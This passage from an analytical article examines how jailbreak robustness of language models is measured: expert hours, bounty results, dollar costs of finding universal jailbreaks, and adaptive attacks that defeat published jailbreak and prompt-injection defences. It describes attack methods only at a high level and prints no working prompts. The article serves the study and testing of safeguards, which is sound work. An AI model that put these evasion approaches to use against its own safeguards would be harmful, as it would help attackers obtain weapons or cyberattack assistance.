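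Neither result rules out a filter that reads the model's internal state while the model runs. Ball and colleagues assume the filter has no such access, and they argue that outside auditors should have it. A developer could also train the model to refuse once it has worked out what a prompt means. The proof about fast external filters doesn't cover either defence, though both might fail for other reasons.

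It also leaves open how much a filter can increase an attacker's work. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, put several kinds of filter around current models and gave the filters increasing amounts of computation. The rate of harmful outputs fell at first, then levelled off above zero. They interpret that level as the lowest rate filtering can achieve. But they judged harm mainly by keywords, a method that Nguyen and colleagues found can greatly overstate an attack's success. Some of the remaining outputs may therefore have been wrongly counted as harmful, and more computation might still lower the rate.

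Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for why a filter's average accuracy isn't enough to judge it. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the chance that such a use gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ the least damage such an answer does. The expected damage per use is then at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of those succeed, and each success does at least $1 million of damage. The expected damage is then at least $5 per use, even if the filter never blocks an ordinary user by mistake. A filter that cut the attacker's success rate to 0.5% would lower this minimum to 50 cents. The impossibility proofs don't determine which of these success rates a particular filter can achieve, so a tester still has to measure the rate.

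## Hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak

Most automated attacks on the best-defended models fail, so a tester learns little from them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), another account of the 7,826-request test mentioned at the start, found that both models stopped nearly all attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies, as a skilled person would.

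For the most serious harms, testers look for a universal jailbreak, because someone trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to a long series of questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that no single automated technique in their tests got answers to all ten of their questions about chemical weapons. People did better in a public challenge, where a pair of participants found a universal jailbreak within a week, according to Anthropic's web post on the same defence, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

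Companies therefore use several measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often the model withstood every attack against the number of attempts, which is an inverted attack curve. That test excluded the separate filters that protect the model in normal use. OpenAI tested the complete system around an earlier model, GPT-5.6, with more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search and with attacks by human experts. When experts succeed, the usual measure of their effort is hours of work.

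### Expert times from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks companies' models to test their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first model, while an expert attacking the second needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Each attack made its model comply with most requests for help with biological misuse.

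Xander Davies, who leads the team that ran these tests, gave two further comparisons in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

| What differed between the two tests | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Harm domain, on the same model | 10 minutes for other harms | 5 hours for biological misuse |
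| Company, for recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Companies build their strongest filters for a few kinds of harm, so a five-hour result for biological misuse is almost no evidence of how long a jailbreak would take for requests outside those filters. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the longer times to investment in this kind of protection, not to models becoming more capable. In a separate public competition, the models' scores on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness.

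In 2026, experts were still finding universal jailbreaks within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date, but the institute developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests in six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent. The earlier seven-hour test covered a different domain, so these results don't show that safeguards have weakened since then.

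The institute's testers also have advantages that most attackers lack. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them access to versions of the model with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. It also switched off some defences so the testers could attack others separately. An outsider with the same skill would probably have needed longer.

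### Thousands of hours against one defence

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen what a user sends and what the main model writes. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Over two months, 183 people actively participated and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six. In many of the best reports, participants had exploited the automated scoring by rewording a question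 until it was nearly harmless or by getting the model to write very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants worked for 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and took 23.7% more compute to run than the model alone. The researchers tested that version with automated attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% against the model alone.

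The public challenge took place in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It had announced cash prizes on the third day, so stronger motivation may partly explain the late successes.

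A total such as 4,720 hours can make an attack look more determined than it was. That total is about 26 hours per active participant, and the public challenge averaged 11 hours per participant. Neither test shows what one expert could achieve in 500 hours.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the defence. The oldest checks requests and answers separately, so an attacker can have the model answer in a code that only makes sense alongside the request. The second uses one filter that reads both together. The third runs a small filter first and sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The fourth uses a probe as its first check. The probe applies a simple formula to the main model's internal state, which the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation.

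In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Attempts | Serious attacks | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
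| Small filter, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in compute is the clearest result. If the oldest version adds about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as in the 2025 paper, the newest adds less than 1%. The refusal rate also fell, but by less than the paper's abstract and introduction suggest. They compare the newest version's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the oldest version's rate was only 0.073% when the researchers measured it again.

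The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the main model, half of the questions and the rewards between tests. In the reward programme, no attack on the third version answered all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the result depends on who took part.

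### What an hour of work measures

The one serious attack on the newest version took its finder 30 hours, while all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. The 30 hours describe only the person who succeeded. Everyone else's result is censored, since they stopped without finding a serious attack, and leaving them out makes the defence look far weaker. If every hour of work by every tester had the same small chance of success, the best estimate of the average time needed would be

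$$\frac{\text{total hours worked}}{\text{number of successes}} = \frac{1{,}736}{1} = 1{,}736 \text{ hours}$$

This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only one success, and its 90% interval is about 370 to 34,000 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that the newest of the four versions had the longest minimum discovery time. That comparison favours a version with few successes, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery.

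The institute's results are also single times. A 1997 experiment by Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson, in which students broke into a university computer system, provides some evidence on how such times vary. Once the students had learned the basics, the times between successful break-ins followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of success per hour were constant. If jailbreak times follow the same distribution, one result of seven hours is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 136 hours.

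Large differences can still be informative. If two times are drawn from the same exponential distribution, the chance that the second is at least k times the first is 1/(1 + k). An increase of at least 40-fold would happen by chance about 2% of the time, while an increase of at least tenfold, such as from 30 minutes to five hours, would happen about 9% of the time. The institute's 40-fold increase is probably real, but its exact size means little, particularly since the 10-minute attack was already public and the figure leaves out the hours its inventor spent.

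The number of hours also depends on the attacker's skill. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, though it gives no number. A novice who can copy an expert's attack needs hardly any time.

Automation makes hours of expert work harder to interpret. Testers of the newest classifiers made about 114 attempts per hour, nearly two a minute, so scripts presumably sent many of them. As AI systems take over more of the search, each hour of expert work will cover more attempts, and the measured time to find a universal jailbreak could fall even if the safeguards stay the same.

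The hours are estimates. Cunningham and colleagues divided the usage logs into five-minute blocks and counted each block in which a tester was active. This method counts time when a script runs unattended but misses time spent planning away from the computer. Sharma and colleagues used a survey of participants to adjust for such errors, and warn that people may have overstated their hours.

Participants also received help that a real attacker would lack. In the public challenge, an automated grader showed immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were right, which takes much longer.

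Finally, testers need to agree on what counts as success, because an attacker might get past a model's own refusals in minutes and still have to get past the classifiers. In June 2026 Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, posted an alleged bypass of Fable 5. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said it had found no evidence of anyone getting dangerous content past its strongest safeguards.

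A model may give poor answers under a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that hide the request and disguise the answer on a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. Reports of the time needed to find a jailbreak should therefore also state how capable the model remains under it.

### Older ratings based on time

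The safe industry solved some of these problems long ago. In the United States, the testing company UL rates a safe TL-15 or TL-30 if its door withstands 15 or 30 minutes of attack. The standard lists the tools testers may use and defines success as opening the door or cutting a six-square-inch hole through it. The testers know how the safe is built, and only the time they spend working on it with a tool counts. Two TL-30 safes have therefore withstood similar attacks, whereas two seven-hour jailbreak results may come from people with quite different tools and information.

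A safe's rating also applies to one safe at a time. A burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe still has to cut into the next, but a jailbreaker can send the same text again or publish it.

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, an evaluator gives an attack points for each of five factors and adds them up. The factors are time and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access, and equipment. In version 3.1 of the evaluation method, an attack scores 0 points for time if it takes up to a day, 4 if it takes up to a month, and 19 if it takes more than six months. It scores 0 for expertise if a layman can carry it out and 6 if it requires an expert.

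On this scale, the institute's 10-minute and seven-hour attacks would both score 0 for time. The seven-hour attack would still score higher overall, because it required an expert to invent something new, while someone with less skill could have copied the 10-minute one. Inside information such as OpenAI provided would add between 3 and 11 points, depending on how closely the company guards it. The point values depend on judgement, but evaluators using this method have to record circumstances that the number of hours alone leaves out.

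*Adversary Work Factor as a Metric for Information Assurance* (2000), by Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood, is the closest precedent for the present use of hours. Schudel and Wood worked on a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They proposed measuring a computer system's strength by recording how much work a red team, a group hired to attack it, had to do. The red team played a defined adversary so that its effort would represent that adversary's and not just reflect the skill of whoever was available. Schudel and Wood presented the idea as a hypothesis that needed more experiments.

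### From hours to expected harm

Whether seven hours is a long time depends on how long an attacker is willing to keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could use the hours testers spend on jailbreaks to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

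1. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that such a novice would need to make.
2. Red-team members try to get those requests answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours each member spent evading safeguards.
3. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds that time whenever a member of the first team would have been banned.
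4. The developer combines the results into E(r), the total time needed to evade safeguards for r requests.

The expected harm per year is then

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Experts estimate p(t) for attackers with no AI model and for attackers with an unprotected one. Safeguards add the evasion time to the second estimate:

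$$p_{\text{protected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Q is the number of requests that an attacker with an unprotected model makes per day. In words, an attacker makes the same progress as before but reaches each point later. The harm that the protected model adds is R for that model minus R with no AI at all. (The paper's formula for the second quantity contains the success chance for an unprotected model, which appears to be a misprint.)

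As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage. Half the attackers give up after 20 working days, 40% after 60 days and 10% after 120 days. Each day of work adds 1/600 to the chance of success with an unprotected model and 1/3,000 without AI. An attacker must first find a universal jailbreak, but every request works after that, so E(r) is the same for any number of requests. Attackers who would do better without the model don't use it.

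| Time to find the jailbreak | Success chance after 20 days | After 60 days | After 120 days | Expected damage per year | Damage added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 3.3% | 10% | 20% | $76.7 million | $61.3 million |
| 1 day | 3.2% | 9.8% | 19.8% | $75.0 million | $59.7 million |
| 40 days | 0.7% | 3.3% | 13.3% | $30.0 million | $14.7 million |
| 100 days | 0.7% | 2% | 4% | $15.3 million | none |

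An attacker as fast as the institute's expert would find the jailbreak in seven hours, which corresponds to the second row, where the safeguards prevent less than 3% of the added damage. If a novice needed 40 days for the same work, the safeguards would prevent about three-quarters of the damage. The developer's estimate of harm therefore depends heavily on how much longer a novice would take than an expert, which none of these tests measured.

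Clymer and colleagues avoid that conversion by making sure the testers are more skilled than the attackers and treating the testers' time as the attackers' time. This is cautious, but it could lead a developer to conclude that useful safeguards are nearly worthless. They acknowledge that their model is a toy with very uncertain inputs and some false assumptions, such as that attempts are independent.

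Attempts stop being independent when someone publishes a jailbreak. Every attacker can then use it, so the "no safeguards" row applies instead of the "40 days" row. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the red team keep working after release and look for jailbreaks online and on black markets. In one simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because each attempt at harm is slow. The proposal gives the developer one month to fix the problem or restrict access. That plan fails for any harm that requires only a few answers and a few days, because the damage could occur before the developer responds.

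## Dollars to find a universal jailbreak

Hours of expert work are hard to compare between models because the experts, tools and rules differ between tests. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, avoided this problem by running the same attacks on four companies' models and adding up what the attempts cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the result as the dollars an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak.

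### How the test worked

The models were Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. Timm and colleagues assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are requests for specific technical information with no stated purpose, and the other half state the harmful aim.

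Plain repetition, which had worked well on Llama 2, rarely worked on these models. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

The attacks were combinations of 67 known techniques, most of which the researchers had adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Each combination has one core technique that carries the request and may add others, such as a persona or an encoding. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

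Running all 1,500 combinations on every request would have cost too much, so each had to pass three stages, separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 (75%) |

A combination that works on only 5% of requests has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing the first stage, while one that works on 80% passes it 99% of the time. Timm and colleagues call a combination a universal jailbreak for a model if it passes the third stage in at least one domain.

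### Counts and average costs

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |

The average cost is the amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying the average by that number gives a total for the random search of about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, or $3.65 and $5.00 per combination. An attacker would try about 16 combinations on Grok before finding one that works, and about 56 on Gemini. Most of the gap between Grok's $58 and Gemini's $278 therefore comes from how often the attacks worked, and the rest from the cost of each try. A company could raise its model's dollar figure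 by charging more per token.

The expert tried half as many combinations as random search but found about six times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok and 13 times as many on Gemini, or 12 and 26 times as many per combination tried. An attacker with the same judgement would need one or two tries to find one on Grok and two or three on Gemini. The dollar figures cover only random search and don't include the value of the expert's experience.

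Random search and the expert mostly found the same weak spots. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. A developer could use cheap random tests to learn which domains need work, though they understate how easily an expert could break the models.

The model's developer mattered more than its age. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, also had no universal jailbreaks in either pool. Grok 4.5 had none for biology, where the expert's choices had produced ten on Grok 4.3, but it did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

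The $58 figure for Grok is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly says the $58 attack extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". No combination was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

### The cost of the first jailbreak

Timm and colleagues also calculate a second figure, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and because many of the 63 may be versions of the same idea. They imagine an attacker who takes combinations in random order, screens each on 8 requests, runs the survivors on a larger sample, and stops at the first one that proves reliable. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

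$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\bigl[8+\bar s\,(K-8)\bigr]\times\frac{n}{\sum_v s_v q_v}\times\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

- The average price of one attempt is c̄, which the researchers calculate from the tokens used and the company's published prices.
- The bracket is the average number of attempts per combination. Every combination gets 8, and the share s̄ that passes the screen goes on to the full sample of K.
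- The first fraction is the number of combinations tried before one succeeds. There are n combinations in the pool, and combination v has a chance s_v of passing the screen and q_v of passing the full test.
- The last fraction raises the cost when the successful combinations resemble one another.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of 1,000 combinations pass the screen, the sum in the denominator is 20, and the last fraction, which corrects for near-duplicates, is 2. With K at 103, each combination takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts on average, or about $1.28. The attacker tries 1,000 / 20 = 50 combinations for $64, and the correction doubles this to $128. Without the screen, every combination would take 103 attempts and the total would be $1,030.

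The screen saves nearly as much in the published figures, cutting the cost for chemical requests on Grok from $719 to $102.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
| Biological | >$14.2k | >$14.2k | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |
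| Cyber | $206 | $581 | >$14.2k | >$14.2k |

For cyber requests on Grok, the launch post gives an average of $24, while the table gives $206. The table's figure is higher because of the longer test for survivors, the counting of borderline jailbreaks as less than one success each, and the correction for near-duplicates. Stopping at the first success doesn't explain the difference. If one combination in 16 works, an attacker trying them in random order will reach the first after about 16 tries, which is also the average number of tries per success.

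Grok's domains even rank differently on the two measures. Cyber is the cheapest to break by the average, but the most expensive of the four breakable domains in the table. Many of the cyber jailbreaks were probably similar to each other or only just reached 75%.

### Correcting for near-duplicates

To measure how alike two jailbreaks are, Timm and colleagues divide the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique common to the whole pool. Two jailbreaks with three techniques each, two of them shared, have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. If ten equally good jailbreaks all overlap with one another by ρ, the effective number of distinct ones is

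$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{10}{1+9\rho}$$

Ten jailbreaks count as ten if they are unrelated and as one if they are identical. If their overlap is 0.5, they count as about 1.8, so the correction multiplies the cost by 5.5.

The paper's correction for near-copies makes the expected cost too high, because the imagined attacker takes combinations from the pool in random order. Only the number of working combinations matters for that attacker, so ten near-copies are as easy to find as ten unrelated jailbreaks. The paper instead compares ten near-copies to a single, slightly larger needle in a haystack, which is harder to find than ten scattered needles. The correction would be more useful as a separate figure for developers, since one fix might block all ten near-copies but only one of ten unrelated attacks.

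### Why the full test uses 103 requests

An attacker who wants a dependable jailbreak has to tell one that works on most requests from one that was lucky. Timm and colleagues choose K so that a combination with a true success rate of 75% passes by luck at most 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 85% passes at least 80% of the time. The usual approximation for such a test is

$$K=\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma(\tau)+0.842\,\sigma(\tau+\delta)}{\delta}\right)^2,\qquad \sigma(p)=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

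Here τ is the 75% bar, δ is the margin of 10 points, and σ(p) is the standard deviation of a single result when the success rate is p. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. Putting in the numbers gives

$$K=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.433+0.842\times0.357}{0.10}\right)^2\approx 102.6$$

which rounds up to 103. The margin largely determines the answer. A margin of 5 points would require 441 requests and a margin of 20 points only 21, and the dollar cost rises and falls roughly in proportion.

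No combination was tested on 103 requests in one domain, because each domain has only 72. The counts of 63 and 18 come from the three-stage test, and 103 is used only to calculate the cost.

The calculation also sets the pass mark too low. Timm and colleagues count a combination as confirmed if it succeeds on 75% of the sample, which is 78 of 103. A combination with a true rate of exactly 75% would reach that mark nearly half the time. Limiting that chance to 5% would require 85 successes. Before this step, the researchers lower measured rates below about 77% and raise those above it, which reduces the chance to a little over a third. The low pass mark makes borderline jailbreaks look more dependable than they are, and so a little cheaper to find.

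Raising the threshold τ lowers the calculated cost, because a stricter threshold needs a smaller sample (142 requests at 60%, 25 at 90%). A true work factor never falls as its target success rate rises. The dollar figures are comparable only at the same τ.

The models stayed in the same order when Timm and colleagues varied the screen, the bar, the margin and the adjustment of measured rates. Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini. They describe the dollar costs as a way to compare models, not as the price that someone without their tools would pay.

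### When nothing is found

Dividing the amount spent by the number of jailbreaks found is impossible when that number is zero. Timm and colleagues use the rule of three, a standard way to set a limit after a run of failures. If a share θ of all combinations is universal, the chance that n random ones include none is

$$(1-\theta)^n\approx e^{-n\theta}$$

This falls to 5% when nθ = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. After n failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that θ is below 3/n and that a success takes more than n/3 tries on average.

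For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,000 failures in the random search put the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks below 0.3%. But with 100 million valid combinations, nearly 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks.

The entry ">$14.2k" is this kind of limit converted into dollars, and it measures how long the testers searched. If they had tried 2,000 combinations and found nothing, the limit would have doubled even though the models had not changed, as with any censored result. The launch post says an attacker would likely need more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak "in this way", which is reasonable only if readers notice that "in this way" restricts the claim to the testers' search method.

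The amount also looks too high. When a search finds nothing, the rule of three supports a lower bound of about a third of the search's cost. The random search on Gemini cost about $5,000 across all five domains. Even if all of that had been spent on biology, the lower bound for biology would be about $1,700, but the table lists more than $14,200.

The same figure appears for all four models, although an attempt on Gemini costs more than one on Grok. It also appears for the attacker who skips the screen and so makes about 13 times as many attempts on each failed combination. Presumably the researchers counted the full test for every combination, at the same price, but the appendix doesn't explain this.

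Timm and colleagues' headline claim that costs vary "by over a hundredfold" depends on that limit. Comparing the share of attacks that were universal avoids the problem. In the random pool, that share was 6.3% for Grok, 1.8% for Gemini and below 0.3% for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Universal jailbreaks were therefore at least 21 times as common for Grok as for either of the last two, and at least six times as common for Gemini. The expert's 500 choices do support a hundredfold gap for Grok, with 77% universal compared with less than 0.6%.

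### Judge errors

Three automated judges scored each answer for compliance, relevance to the request, and coverage of a list of harmful details. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it satisfied all three. On 600 human-labelled answers, the combined verdict wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

False alarms matter less here than in a test that stops at the first success, because a combination needs 54 successes and a 2.3% error rate would produce only one or two. Missed jailbreaks matter more, because at these error rates a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. Grok and Gemini therefore probably have more than 63 and 18 universal jailbreaks, respectively, at the stated bar.

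In biology the judges missed a third of real jailbreaks, so a combination that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average. If the misses were random, it would pass the third stage only about 8% of the time. This could partly explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini look so strong in biology, though the misses can't have been entirely random, since ten biology jailbreaks passed on Grok 4.3. There is also direct evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini are better protected in biology. With no jailbreak added, the companies' systems blocked more than 80% of biology requests to Grok 4.5 and nearly all of those to Gemini before the model answered, but none of the explosives requests to either.

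Missed jailbreaks are a less likely explanation for the zeros at Anthropic and OpenAI, because people read 100 answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks after a second review.

The judges didn't check whether the answers were correct. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and co-wrote the leaderboard report, described two studies of jailbreaking's effect on accuracy in his July interview with The Cognitive Revolution. In one, jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but in the newer one, recent models lost almost none. He concluded that developers shouldn't rely on this loss of accuracy for safety.

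### Attacks outside the pool

Every attack in the pool is fixed before the test starts. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies because running such a search for each request and model would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can work especially well on the best-defended models, which are the ones where the test found nothing.

Other testers have found jailbreaks where the pool found none. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that government testers had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, though neither pool produced one. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that obtained help with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent about $330 on an automated adaptive attack that got past Anthropic's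 Constitutional Classifiers, though the answers it obtained to harmful questions were less complete than FAR.AI's bar requires.

A narrower jailbreak can do damage without appearing in these figures. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for a limited set of cyber requests.

The dollar figures also leave out the labour of collecting the techniques and writing the software, and the cost of replacing banned accounts. Gleave thinks bans are a weak obstacle for now because resellers sell new accounts cheaply. He suggests that companies require a minimum deposit, which would add a known amount to the cost of each new account. The leaderboard doesn't yet include open-weight models. FAR.AI says it has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

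All four companies have released successors to their July models. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models appear, but the July costs don't necessarily apply to them. Two newer trackers measure success rates instead of costs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 5.7% chance that one attempt will break Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against chemical misuse, and a 1.4% chance for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that includes a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks. Neither tracker measures what an attacker would pay for a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of a domain.

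### Bounties as a market price

The launch post warns readers not to treat its dollar figures as market prices, which would include much of what the figures omit. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter argued in the early 2000s that the best measure of a system's strength is the cost to break it, and that a company could find this cost by offering a reward for a new flaw. Anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward would have a reason to do so and collect the difference. An unclaimed reward therefore suggests that the cost is higher than the reward, and a claimed one suggests that it is no higher, at least for the person who claimed it. The company can raise its offer until someone sells it a flaw.

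Such a price covers labour and failed attempts, and the finder may use any method, including the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. It requires no formula for near-duplicates or sample sizes, but someone still has to judge whether the jailbreak is universal.

No one claimed Anthropic's offer of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its prototype classifiers, after an estimated 4,720 hours of work. In its public challenge in February 2025, Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of newer safeguards. The offers are close to FAR.AI's $14,200 only by coincidence, because they are rewards for a jailbreak found by any method, while FAR.AI's figure is a limit on computing charges for a fixed pool.

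The rewards are also a poor guide to labour costs. At an assumed $50 an hour, 4,720 hours would be worth $236,000, and the rule of three would put the average cost of a universal jailbreak for the prototype at more than about $79,000. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the public challenge, so its prizes paid roughly $15 an hour. Many of them evidently worked for interest or reputation. A company that relied on such people would pay less for a jailbreak than an attacker who had to hire a team.

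Schechter's method works only if the company keeps raising an unclaimed reward and lets enough skilled people compete for it. A fixed offer of $25,000 doesn't show whether a system would cost $30,000 or $3 million to break. People who find jailbreaks must also expect the company to accept their reports. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a serious universal jailbreak, one developer replied that it was not on the company's roadmap, while another treated the same kind of result as its highest priority.

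Someone who finds a jailbreak may also be able to sell it for more than the company's reward, which would then remain unclaimed even though the system had been broken. Gleave says jailbreaks of the strongest models take a determined expert weeks to find, and he expects them to become assets like zero-days, the undisclosed software flaws that governments and criminals buy.

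## Where the comparison with cryptography fails

Someone who knows that AES-128 has 128 bits of security can safely assume that no attacker will find the key by searching for it. A $278 figure for a universal jailbreak doesn't support a similar conclusion, even if the testers measured it correctly, because a cheaper attack may exist, whoever finds the jailbreak may share it with thousands of people, and an attacker who can't afford to break one model may use another.

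### Cheaper attacks

A measured work factor is only an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs, and for language models that bound has often been far too high. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates (ASR) near zero, but their tests usually used fixed lists of known attacks, or general methods such as GCG that were not adapted to the defence.

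Nasr and colleagues did adapt their attacks. They used gradient search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and a genetic search in which a language model proposes changes to earlier prompts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The table shows the success rates of the automated attacks on six of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Main threat | Adaptive ASR |
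|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text the model should trust | prompt injection | above 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised safety instruction | jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on examples of attacks | jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | prompt injection | 96% |
| PIGuard | screens text with a separate small model | prompt injection | 71% |
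| MELON | runs the model twice and compares its actions | prompt injection | 76% |

Fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The attack success rate against MELON rose to 95% once the attacker knew how the defence worked. Most of the evidence concerns prompt injection, because only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, but both of those defences failed almost completely.

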